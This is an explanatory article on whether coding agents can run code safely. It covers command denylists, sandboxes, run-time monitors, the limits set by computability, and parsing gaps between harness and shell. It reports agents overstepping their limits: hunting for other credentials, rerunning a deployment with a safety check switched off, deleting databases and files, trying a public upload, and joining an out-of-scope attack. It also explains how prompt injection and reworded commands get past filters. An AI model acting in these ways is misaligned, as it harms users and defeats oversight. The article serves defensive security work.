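# Can Language Models Safely Run Code? Command Filters, Sandboxes and Permission Models

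## How a language model comes to run code, and what can go wrong

A language model produces text and cannot open a file, delete a folder or send an email on its own. It gains these abilities when a developer connects it to ordinary software that reads its output, carries out the actions it finds there, and returns the results to the model. A model running in such a loop is called an agent, and the software around it is called a harness. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor all work this way. They read and change the files in a programming project and run programs and shell commands, often on the user's own machine. A shell is a program, such as Bash, that reads lines of text and starts other programs in response.

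Suppose a developer's project folder contains a failing test and a file of passwords, secrets.env. (A test is a short program that runs part of the project and compares the result with the right answer.) The developer tells an agent to "fix the failing test" and leaves it to work unattended. The agent must be able to run the tests, but it must not reveal the passwords or damage anything outside the folder. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the team that attacks the company's own systems to test them, notes that developers' machines often hold secrets in the folder where the agent is working.

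### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex gets from a request to a result, and other coding agents follow much the same pattern. For the failing test it goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt: general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note of the current folder and shell, and the developer's request. It sends the prompt to the model.
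2. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call. A tool call is structured text. It names a tool, such as "shell", and supplies arguments: the command that starts the tests, the folder to run it in, perhaps a time limit.
3. The harness checks the call. Depending on its settings it runs the command at once, asks the developer, or refuses.
4. If the call passes, the harness starts a shell or an interpreter (a program that runs source code directly, such as Python) as a new process on the operating system. OpenAI's sample code for a local shell tool collects whatever the new process prints, and reports an error if the process ends with a failure code.
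5. The harness appends this output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. Bolin mentions that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. For the request "fix the failing tests", Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six plausible steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read those files, edit them, and run the tests again.

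The model never touches the machine directly. It chooses the tool call, and as Plaskett (2026) points out in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, the harness has to stop the call if it is dangerous. Codex's harness puts a message in the prompt that describes which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission. The message helps the model waste less time trying actions that aren't allowed, but other software has to enforce the limits.

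The loop can also leak private data. Whatever a tool returns goes into the prompt, which the agent usually sends over the internet to the company that runs the model. If the agent prints the contents of secrets.env while looking around the folder, the passwords leave the machine on the next turn, even if there is no attacker and no command mentions the network.

### Processes and ambient authority

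A process is a running program, together with its memory and a label identifying the user it belongs to. When the harness starts the tests, the operating system creates a process and normally labels it with the developer's account. The process can do arithmetic by itself, but to open a file, start another program or connect to the network, it must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a request known as a system call. For a file, the kernel compares the label with the file's permissions and grants or refuses the request, regardless of why the process made it. Any program the process starts gets the same label and usually a copy of the process's environment variables, which are named settings where developers often keep passwords.

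Ambient authority is the set of rights a program gets from whoever started it, without anyone granting them for the task. A test runner needs to read the project's source code and record which tests passed. With ambient authority, it can also read the developer's private login keys, delete family photographs, and upload either to a stranger. Anthropic acknowledges this in its guide to Claude Code: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

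Desktop computers have worked this way for decades, and people mostly put up with it because a person chose each command. An agent's commands carry the same account label in the kernel as the developer's own, but a model chooses them, quickly and in large numbers, partly based on text the developer has never read.

This risk is accepted mainly because an agent that can't run code is of limited use as a programmer. NVIDIA notes that in test-driven work the agent has to write code and execute it to observe the result. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes an agent that adds a "like" button by reading the code, making the edit and running the tests before it hands the work back. When an agent builds a large program, the compiler's error messages reveal problems that reading the source does not. In data analysis, a model that tries to add up a hundred thousand numbers by reading them will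 probably get the sum wrong, while a three-line script will get it right. Taking execution away from the agent also removes less risk than it seems to, because the developer then runs the same tests by hand, usually without reading every line first, and the code has the same rights as before.

### Four sources of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. It gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a misaligned model.

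An overeager action serves the user's task but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking permission, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials that might work. This behaviour is hard to spot because it involves no malice and is, in a sense, good problem-solving. In the failing-test job, the equivalent would be an agent that opens secrets.env to look for credentials when a test can't reach a database.

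Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give the idea an exact definition. Let $A$ be the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An operation $op$ is overeager when

$$op \notin A \;\wedge\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\vee\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right)$$

An agent oversteps when it performs an operation the user did not authorise, and that operation either changes something or reads something on a list of sensitive places drawn up in advance. For example, if secrets.env is on the list, an agent that opens it without authorisation has overstepped even if it changes nothing.

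Qu and colleagues then built 500 scenarios and ran about 7,500 trials on four coding agents. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, one of which is an old-looking backup that is the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted it. Some prompts came in pairs that were identical except for one block stating what the user consented to. Claude Code's overeager rate was 0.0% with the block and 17.1% without it. The 17.1% isn't an estimate of the rate in everyday work, because every scenario contains bait. But the gap between the two rates is hard to dismiss, and a prompt like "fix the failing test" has no such block. They regard the block as a flaw in test design, since an agent that reads the boundary in the prompt no longer has to infer it. For a developer, including such a block also looks like an easy precaution, at least for the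 limits the developer thinks to write down.

An agent can also do damage by mistaking what it is acting on, unlike an overeager agent, which knows what it is touching but is wrong about whether it is allowed to. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "'The database is destroyed. It's my fault': how an AI reported its mistake"), describes an agent that mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Speed makes such errors worse. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that mishandled junctions, which are Windows folder entries that lead to another folder. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which treats the story as an allegation, says the deletion took 103 seconds, so even a developer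 at the keyboard would have had little chance to intervene.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in material that the agent will read, and the text makes the agent follow the outsider's instructions instead of the user's. Agents are vulnerable to this because the loop puts file contents, web pages and test output into the same prompt as the user's request. NVIDIA considers prompt injection the primary threat to coding agents and lists several sources, including malicious code repositories, proposed changes from strangers, and the instruction files that agents read when they start.

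The last source is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) has since documented OpenAI agents that joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 while recognising that it was outside the scope of their assigned tasks. These were not Anthropic's models, but the incident is a real example of this kind of risk.

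Anthropic and NVIDIA design their controls around different risks on this list. Anthropic tuned its reviewing model to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, because it had examples of those. NVIDIA leaves users to deal with inaccurate output and aims its mandatory controls at injection, so it puts blocking network access to unknown sites first. That block helps a great deal against data theft, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder by mistake.

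A control that refuses an action doesn't need to know the agent's motive. Rashidi (2026) argues in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that a perfectly aligned model can still run a dangerous action if nothing around it limits what is possible, and that an attacker who has taken over the model gains nothing if the system refuses the action. This seems right, but the motive affects how hard the agent will try to get around the refusal. An agent that has merely confused two databases will probably stop when something blocks it, while one under an attacker's direction may look for another route. An overeager agent may do the same. Anthropic's log includes one that failed a safety check before a deployment and tried again with the check switched off.

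### What "safe" could mean

People who ask whether an agent can run code safely may have quite different things in mind.

People who ask whether a model can run code safely may mean that secrets stay secret. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example from inside the company. After an upload to a company drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the reviewing model blocked it. Publishing would have exposed the report without breaking anything or changing any files.

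They may mean that files and services stay intact. In another incident Anthropic describes there, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Even perfect protection for secrets would not have stopped these actions.

The code a model runs should also be limited in the resources it can use. A repaired test that never finishes can occupy a processor all night, and a program that keeps starting copies of itself can freeze the machine. Rashidi notes that a standard industry list of risks for language-model applications includes unbounded consumption. The time limit in a tool call handles the simplest case.

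Finally, "safe" may mean that someone can reverse the damage. Anthropic included reversibility in a severity scale it used to grade real sessions. Zero is a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Seven is harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Ten is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code. A botched edit to the failing test scores near zero, which is a good reason to let the agent edit freely and to focus on protecting secrets.env and everything outside the folder.

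An agent can stay within all of these limits and still introduce a bug into the program it repairs.

### Where a control can act

The harness can first intervene before a command runs, by comparing it with a list, asking the developer, or passing the tool call to a reviewing model. A check that examines only the command's text or parsed structure is a syntactic control. Because it happens before the run, it can miss what the command later sets off. A single-word command may start the tests, and the tests can then start further programs, which, as NVIDIA stresses, the harness can neither monitor nor control.

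A control can also sit inside the interpreter. If the language has no function for opening a network connection, no program written in it can open one. This control is hard to apply to the failing test because the project's author wrote the test for ordinary Python, which has such functions.

The operating system sits below the interpreter. A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, network and other resources that a running program can reach, and the kernel can apply it to every process the tests start, whatever the language. This addresses the timing problem. But if the boundary is drawn around the project folder, programs can still reach secrets.env inside it, so that file needs its own rule. Developers also shouldn't assume that the sandbox is on. Plaskett found in May 2026 that Cursor's desktop editor on macOS had its sandbox on by default, while the terminal version of Claude Code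 had its sandbox off and relied on permission rules.

Egress control limits where a program may send data over the network. Tests that have read the passwords can then do little with them, as long as the rule covers every route out. One of those routes is the harness's own connection to the model, which has to stay open for the agent to work.

After the run, the developer can only repair any damage. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo a bad change. The copies don't cover remote databases, outside services or deployments. If the passwords in secrets.env have leaked, restoring files won't help, and the developer has to change every password.

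## Why a program's text does not settle what it will do

A harness that checks a command before running it has only the command's text to go on. The developer cares about the effect: whether the passwords in secrets.env leave the machine, and whether the family photographs are still there afterwards. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, make this gap precise for denylists, which are lists of commands that a harness refuses. A rule on such a list, $r$, takes a command and its arguments and returns a verdict. An operation, $o$, takes one state of the machine to another:

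$$r: C \times A^n \to \{\text{block}, \text{pass}\} \qquad\qquad o: S \to S$$

Here $C$ is the set of available commands, $A$ the set of possible argument strings, and $S$ the set of possible states of, say, the file system. $r$ does not refer to $S$. Two commands that look nothing alike can carry out the same operation, and a rule that matches one may well miss the other. Most of the real denylists that Chen and Lin tested fail this way.

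Part of the problem is missing information. The one-word command that starts the tests doesn't show what is in the test files or the installed libraries. A more thorough harness could gather and check all the source code that is about to run, but even the complete source code doesn't settle what a program will do.

### One file name, many spellings

The simplest filter for stopping programs from opening a file named notes.txt searches each program's text for that name. But a general-purpose language lets a program build the name from pieces. The programmer can choose whether to split the name at each of the eight gaps between its nine characters, which gives $2^8 = 256$ ways to write it. Many languages also offer several ways to write a single character, such as the character itself or its code number in different notations. With four spellings per character, even the unsplit name can be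 written in $4^9 = 262{,}144$ ways. Combining the splits with the spellings gives $2^8 \times 4^9 = 67{,}108{,}864$ ways to write the name.

A filter can handle this much without listing 67 million spellings. It can decode the characters, join the pieces, and compare the result with the name. Compilers routinely do similar work.

It is harder to tell from a program's text which file it will open when the program computes the name. It can work out the characters by arithmetic, take them from another file, or open whichever file comes third in the folder. Its text then doesn't contain the name notes.txt in any form. This can happen even when nobody is trying to hide anything. A backup script that copies every file in a folder opens notes.txt without naming it, and so does a search tool that looks for a word in every file.

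A filter's author also cannot list every program that has a given effect. Anyone can lengthen a program with a step that changes nothing, so the list would be infinite. A finite rule can still cover infinitely many programs, as "reject any program that contains the letter q" does. An exact filter is possible only if some finite rule picks out all the programs that have the effect and no others.

### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

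The mathematician H. G. Rice showed in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) that no general method can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given property of what it computes. This holds for every such property that some programs have and others lack. The theorem applies to whether a program eventually prints the number 7, for example, but not to whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which is a property of the text that anyone can check by counting.

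Rice's result is about the numbers a program outputs, so it doesn't cover opening a file. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) extends the limit to every kind of visible action, but proving it for secrets.env takes only a few lines.

The halting problem is to determine, for any program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it. Suppose some program $D$ could. Then a programmer could write another program, $G$, that runs $D$ on $G$'s own text, then loops forever if $D$ outputs "stops" and stops if $D$ outputs "runs forever". $D$ is wrong about $G$ either way, so $D$ cannot exist.

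Now suppose that a harness had a perfect checker for the rule "never reads secrets.env".

1. Take any program $P$ that only calculates and never touches the file.
2. Add one line at the end: read secrets.env. Call the longer program $P'$.
3. If $P$ stops, $P'$ reaches its last line and reads the file. If $P$ runs forever, $P'$ never gets there.
4. Run the checker on $P'$. The verdict "reads the file" means that $P$ stops, and the verdict "never reads it" means that $P$ runs forever.

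The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist either. The dangerous line in $P'$ is easy to find because it contains the file name, and the only difficulty is determining whether the program ever reaches that line.

Pérez-Acle describes a short program that goes through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a checker would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program as safe. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Mathematicians know of no exception below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so a trial run of any practical length would look fine.

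If $P'$ reads the file, anyone who runs it for long enough will see that happen, but no amount of running can prove that it never will. Pérez-Acle shows that no other system of finite, machine-checkable evidence works for every harmless program either.

### Missed harm and over-blocking

Rice acknowledged that his result has limits: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The theorem rules out a check that always returns an answer, never accepts a harmful program, and never rejects a harmless one. A check that gives up any one of these properties is still possible.

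Where safety matters, designers usually choose to reject some harmless programs. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that when a rule can't be fully checked before a program runs, a checker that works in advance can only enforce a stricter, checkable rule instead. The paper's example is the rule that a program must eventually stop. A checker can enforce it by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps, but it will then reject a good program that stops at step 101. The verifier for eBPF, a system for loading small programs into an operating system's kernel, likewise admits only programs it can prove safe.

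Pérez-Acle expresses the aim with sets. Let $H$ be all the harmless programs, $N$ the ones the user actually needs to run, and $L$ the ones the check lets through. The check does its job if

$$N \subseteq L \subseteq H$$

No checker can decide membership of $H$, but if $N$ is modest enough, a decidable $L$ may fit between $N$ and $H$. One way to keep $N$ modest is to restrict the language. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) mentions that halting is decidable for some languages expressive enough to write device drivers.

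Strict checkers look poorly suited to ordinary coding work. To let the failing test through, a strict checker would have to prove that neither the test nor any library it loads ever opens secrets.env, and a single library that opens files under computed names could make this impossible to prove. Strict checkers are also sensitive to coding style. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, study abstract interpretation, which analyses a program using approximate values, such as "some positive number", in place of exact ones. It doesn't miss violations, but its precision depends on how the code is written, so it can pass one program and raise a false alarm on another that does exactly the same thing.

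Many checks simply estimate, and accept errors in both directions. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the exact trade-off for a gate that allows or blocks an agent's actions. Fix the information the gate has about each action, and let $\beta$ be the share of harmful actions that the developer will tolerate missing. Then

$$B(\beta) = \min_{\text{rules with miss rate} \,\le\, \beta} \; \Pr(\text{block} \mid \text{harmless})$$

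is the smallest share of harmless actions that any rule must block. Lowering $\beta$ never lowers $B$. Combining several judges or wrapping them in extra logic doesn't help if they all work from the same information, though better information can. This holds for a single decision whose circumstances don't depend on the gate. In a real session the agent may react to a refusal, and then the curve alone no longer predicts the outcome.

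Ray's measurements show that reducing missed attacks can mean blocking many harmless instructions. In one test, 23 judges, all language models or specialised guard models, scored 132 short instructions, of which 35 were attack goals. When Ray calibrated the judges to a target of at most 5% missed attacks, they all blocked every instruction. At a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks and blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. A well-built system would probably do better, because the test gave the instructions without context and 35 attacks is a small sample for calibration.

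However, live runs gave similar results. A small model acting as the gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A second gate blocked only 12% of calls, but attacks still succeeded in 30 of the 949 episodes.

### Finite machines and simple code

The halting proof assumes unlimited time and memory, and real computers have neither. A program with $m$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^m$ different states. If it runs for $2^m$ steps without reading the file, and receives no new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. So a machine could in principle always find out whether the program will read the file. But for $m = 300$, less than forty bytes, $2^m$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

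If the harness kills the tests after ten minutes, the check only has to cover those ten minutes. Pérez-Acle proves that even with such a limit, no check can be both fast and perfect. Given a limit of $T$ steps, a program can run the checker on its own text, perform the forbidden action if the verdict is "permitted", and do nothing otherwise. Any checker that finishes early enough for the program to act within the limit is wrong about this program. A checker that is always right must therefore run for roughly $T$ steps on some programs, which is as long as running them would take.

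Pérez-Acle also built such programs and used them to test eight checkers at eight time limits. The checker that simulated the whole run was right every time, while the other seven, including one that searched the text for the forbidden operation, were always wrong. In the worst case, a perfect check before the run takes about as much computation as running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action.

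A reasonable objection is that these are worst cases, and most of the code that agents write is short and undisguised. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and only 1.6% of them performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, a trial run of 8 steps missed 30.2% of those that performed it, while one of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Trial runs of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". Random instructions don't resemble a real test suite, but practical experience also supports the objection. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that engineers have built a variety of tools that approximate termination analysis despite Turing's proof.

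A text filter's usefulness therefore depends on why the agent is doing something dangerous. An agent that confuses two databases will probably use an ordinary deletion command, and a filter that covers ordinary deletion commands will catch it. But someone planting a prompt injection can study the filter before choosing the wording. Chen and Lin assume that the attacker knows the whole denylist, which is realistic because developers often keep the list in the project's repository.

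Overeager agents fall in between. They don't disguise their commands, but they may try a different one after a refusal. If the check allows only programs it has proved harmless, these retries only waste time. But if the check blocks only a list of known bad forms, a retry may get a harmful command past it.

### What a monitor can enforce

The harness can also let the program run without checking its text first, and block the forbidden step if the program attempts it. Software that intercepts file requests can let $P$ run indefinitely and refuse the read if $P'$ ever reaches its last line, without determining in advance whether $P$ halts. Hamlen and colleagues explain that this is how run-time monitors enforce rules that no check of the text can decide.

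Working at this level also solves the spelling problem, because all 67 million ways of writing notes.txt end in a request to the kernel to open the same file. So does a name that the program computed.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce at all. A monitor has a record of the steps taken so far in one run, and nothing else. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all possible runs of a program, $\sigma$ a run, $\tau$ the beginning of a run, and $\sigma[..i]$ the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$. Write $\text{ok}(\sigma)$ if $\sigma$ is acceptable. Then an enforceable rule must satisfy three conditions:

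$$\text{Rule}(\Pi) \iff \forall \sigma \in \Pi:\ \text{ok}(\sigma)$$

$$\neg\,\text{ok}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall \sigma:\ \neg\,\text{ok}(\tau\sigma)$$

$$\neg\,\text{ok}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \neg\,\text{ok}(\sigma[..i])$$

Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone, nothing that happens later can undo a violation, and every violation happens at a definite step. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether a read has happened. It allows everything before a read and stops the program at the first attempt to send after one.

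A monitor can't enforce the rule "the tests eventually finish", because a run that hasn't finished yet might still do so. It can enforce "the tests run for at most ten minutes" by killing them when the time is up. Ray extends this limitation to gates on tool calls, using the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A gate can't reverse a payment once it has been made, and refusing the payment as a precaution also blocks an agent that would have confirmed it.

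Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to work. The monitor must be out of the program's reach, so that the program can't alter the monitor's record, and it must intercept every route to the forbidden effect. Schneider warns that a system may contain many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". A denylist's author faces the same kind of problem, but the monitor's is much smaller because a kernel offers a few hundred system calls, while a command can be written in unlimited ways.

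The monitor must also be able to act in time. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back by force. Suppose a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to a second program, and then the first program uses it again. A monitor can detect this violation only when it is too late to prevent it.

### Secrets and runs that did not happen

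A natural rule for the failing test, "no secret influences the output", fails Schneider's first condition. Imagine two test programs that both read secrets.env when they start, as a test that needs a database might. One always prints "ok". The other prints "ok" if the password begins with a letter from A to M, and "done" otherwise. If the developer's password begins with H, a monitor of system calls records the same steps for both programs: open the file, read it, print "ok". But only the second program's output reveals, to anyone who knows its code, which half of the alphabet the password starts in.

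A monitor with only this record must treat both programs alike. They differ in what they would have printed if the password had been different, and that run never took place. For a secret consisting of a single bit, Pérez-Acle writes the rule as

$$\text{Out}(p, 0) = \text{Out}(p, 1)$$

where $\text{Out}(p, h)$ is everything that program $p$ publishes when the secret is $h$. The equation compares two runs, and a monitor only ever has one.

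Hamlen and colleagues found, for a similar rule, that a monitor cannot in general check a program by running it with two different passwords and comparing the outputs. Two equivalent runs can proceed at different speeds, so the monitor might have to wait indefinitely for the slower one. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, such a comparison wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, and longer trial runs did not reduce the share. The wrongly rejected programs published the same endless output at different speeds in the two runs. An error rate this low would be tolerable in practice, but even if the outputs for two passwords match, a third password could produce a different output.

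Monitors meant to stop leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule in place of the real one, as Schneider notes. The rule "no sending after reading" keeps the password off the network, but it also stops a harmless test that reads the database password and then connects to the database. Applied to a whole coding agent, the rule would end the session at the next turn after the agent had read any protected file, because the harness contacts the model then. Finer rules track which data came from the secret, but they need more machinery.

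Hamlen and colleagues describe a way to enforce some of these rules without detecting violations. Suppose a folder contains a file whose existence must stay hidden, so a program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. No monitor can enforce this rule, but software can rewrite the program before it runs so that every listing of the folder leaves the file out. The rewritten program can't react to the file, and it behaves as before if it would have ignored the file anyway, so nobody has to work out beforehand which it would have done.

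The developer can apply the same idea to the failing test by running it in a copy of the project where secrets.env holds a dummy password. Whatever the test code does with that file, its output cannot depend on the real password unless the process can get it another way, such as from an environment variable.

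## Lists of permitted and forbidden commands

Despite these limits, most harnesses still check a command's text before running it. Chen and Lin describe an arrangement that Claude Code, Codex and other terminal agents share, though the details differ. The harness refuses any command on a denylist and immediately runs any command on an allowlist. It sends everything else to a reviewer, usually the user and sometimes a second model.

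*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that blocks six kinds of command by default, including recursive deletion and pushing code to a remote repository. It runs thirteen read-only commands without approval, such as those that list a folder's contents or print a file. A command that starts the tests is on neither list, so the harness requires approval before running it.

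### Which rule wins

A command can match several rules, so the order in which the harness checks them matters. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. It applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. So a developer who denies every command of a cloud provider's tool can't exempt one harmless subcommand by adding a narrower allow rule.

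Other products resolve conflicts between rules differently. Docker's *Permissions* says that deny rules are checked first, then allow rules, then ask rules. Suppose a developer allows all git commands and adds an ask rule for the ones that delete files. Claude Code will ask before deleting, but under Docker's order the allow rule matches first, so the deletion goes ahead without asking. OpenAI's *Rules* describes a third scheme, in which Codex applies the strictest decision among all matching rules.

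### Prefixes and wildcards

Codex compares a rule with the beginning of a command's argument list. A rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change, matches those three words followed by anything. It doesn't match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`, although the command does the same thing.

Claude Code compares the text of a command with its rules, and an asterisk in a rule stands for any text. The rule `git log *` allows commands that show a project's history, while `git *` allows every git command, including those that discard work. The space in `ls *` limits the rule to `ls`, the program that lists a folder. Without the space, `ls*` also covers `lsof`, which lists open files.

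Anthropic warns that patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments are fragile, because the same request can be written with its options in another order or its address in a variable. If an allow rule misses such a variation, the developer is asked for approval unnecessarily, but if a deny rule misses it, the rule doesn't block the command. Codex lets whoever writes a rule attach examples that should and shouldn't match, and tests them when it loads the rule. This catches mistakes in the pattern, but only for commands the writer thought of.

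### The shell rewrites the command

Bash does a good deal of work between receiving a line of text and starting a program. It splits the line into separate commands, replaces variables with their values and wildcards with the names of matching files, runs any nested commands and inserts their output, and removes quotation marks. Only then does it start each program with the resulting list of arguments. If notes.txt is the only text file in a folder, these three lines start the same program with the same argument:

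```
cat notes.txt
cat "notes.txt"
cat *.txt
```

A filter that compares the raw text with `cat notes.txt` catches only the first line.

Parsing the command before matching narrows this gap. Claude Code splits a line into its parts and runs it without asking only if every part is allowed. A deny rule applies if any part matches it, including a command nested inside another. Claude Code also removes certain wrappers, so a rule for `npm test` covers the same command with a time limit in front. If it can't parse a command, or the command is longer than 10,000 characters, it asks the user.

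Codex parses less, splitting a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators. Otherwise it treats the whole script as one command, so a rule that allows one harmless command in it can't approve the rest. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true of allow rules. But a rule that forbids one command inside the script doesn't match either, and the outcome then depends on Codex's other settings.

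A parser in the harness can still interpret a command differently from the shell. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) examined eight coding agents and found that all of them check a command and then pass the original text to a shell, which parses it again. Li ran each test command through the agent's checker and, separately, through Bash in an isolated container, recording which programs started and which files changed. Li counted a violation when the checker allowed a command whose effects broke the policy.

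Li traced the violations to 17 causes, seven of them differences in parsing. One was a defect in a shared parsing library that hid a second command from two agents' checkers. In another agent, the checker correctly detected a nested command and returned "ask", but an allow rule then overrode that result. Li reported the defects to the vendors in November 2026 and withheld the details until they could fix them.

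Under a read-only policy, the eight checkers allowed between 0.9% and 45.9% of 968 hostile commands. The three that allowed the fewest also sent 11% to 23% of harmless read-only commands to the user, while the other five sent fewer than 4%. This is roughly the trade-off Ray describes, although a checker with a bug can do badly on both measures.

According to SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks*, the security company Adversa AI tested eleven open-source agents popular in May 2026 and found that in ten of them, the command Bash ran could differ from the text the agent had checked.

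### How complete real denylists are

Even if the harness and the shell parsed every command identically, a denylist could still leave out commands that do the same thing as the ones on it. Chen and Lin measured how often this happens.

They first had to decide what each list was trying to prevent. Interviewing the authors of well over a thousand lists wasn't practical, so they inferred the purpose from the rules. Let $P_o$ be all the commands on a machine, with their arguments, that perform an operation $o$, and let $B_L$ be all the commands that a list $L$ blocks. Then $L$ blocks the operation if

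$$P_o \cap B_L \neq \emptyset$$

That is, the list stops at least one way of performing it. For a blocked operation, there are two possibilities:

$$\text{fully blocked: } P_o \subseteq B_L \qquad\qquad \text{incompletely blocked: } P_o \not\subseteq B_L$$

An operation is fully blocked if the list stops every command that performs it. (The formula in the paper contains a stray "not" that reverses this condition, but the sentence below it gives the intended meaning.) If a list blocks `cat notes.txt` but not `head notes.txt`, which prints the first lines of the same file, then reading notes.txt is incompletely blocked. If the list blocks none of the commands that perform an operation, the operation counts as neither fully nor incompletely blocked, since whoever wrote the list may not have wanted to prevent it.

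The study covers seven operations on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions, and changing ownership. It leaves out network access because confirming the effects would have required simulated servers. Chen and Lin's software, ShellSieve, looks for gaps as follows:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a command's documentation and proposes operations the command might perform, with suitable arguments.
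2. ShellSieve runs the command in a sandbox and checks its effect. To test reading, it puts a random marker in a file and looks for the marker in the command's output.
3. If the test fails, the model receives the error and can revise its proposal, for up to five rounds.
4. ShellSieve does this both for the commands on a denylist and for the other commands on the machine. If an unlisted command performs an operation that the list blocks, it counts as a gap.

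The sandbox run keeps the model's false proposals out of the results. The model can still miss real gaps, so the figures are a lower bound.

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. For each of seven operations, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that blocked it did so incompletely. Most of the lists came from little-known projects, and only eleven came from projects with at least a thousand GitHub stars. Popular projects did somewhat better on four of the operations, but their rate of incomplete blocking was above 44.4% on every operation. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, so an attacker could afford to search a particular list for gaps.

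They then tested three explanations for the gaps:

- **Authors don't know the commands.** Chen and Lin ranked commands by how widely people use them on Debian, a version of Linux. For every operation except deletion, less popular commands were clearly more likely to be gaps. They count this explanation as confirmed.
- **Authors leave useful commands off on purpose.** A command that can perform several operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for a command that performs only one. Chen and Lin count this as confirmed too, but the comparison says little about what authors intended. A command with more abilities has more chances to be a gap, even if its omission was an oversight.
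- **The commands' abilities are hidden.** If so, gaps should be more common among commands whose short public help pages don't mention the operation. The reverse was true: 40.1% of commands whose page mentioned it were gaps, against 5.7% of the rest. Chen and Lin reject the explanation. But the second group includes commands that can't perform the operation at all, which would lower its rate in any case, so hidden abilities may matter more than this suggests.

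To block all file reading on the test machine, someone would have to add an average of 217 commands to each denylist. The average was 54 for deletion and only 3 for changing permissions, so a complete denylist is more realistic for some operations than for others. A list that blocked every command able to read a file would also block much of what programmers use, and installing new software could add file-reading commands that the list doesn't cover.

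An incomplete list may still be useful. A command the list misses goes to a reviewer unless another rule allows it, though Chen and Lin argue that users approve nearly everything. Some authors probably wanted only to prevent honest mistakes, which usually involve common commands.

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted malicious material in 23 coding tasks and ran six harnesses with various protections on and off. Denylists and allowlists both reduced the effects of the attacks. Task completion rose with denylists and fell slightly with allowlists, while cutting off the network reduced it by 24.5 percentage points. However, permitted tools and commands sometimes left another route to a forbidden operation. Someone who had studied a particular list would probably find such routes more often than someone using attacks prepared in advance.

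### Why allowlists fail more safely

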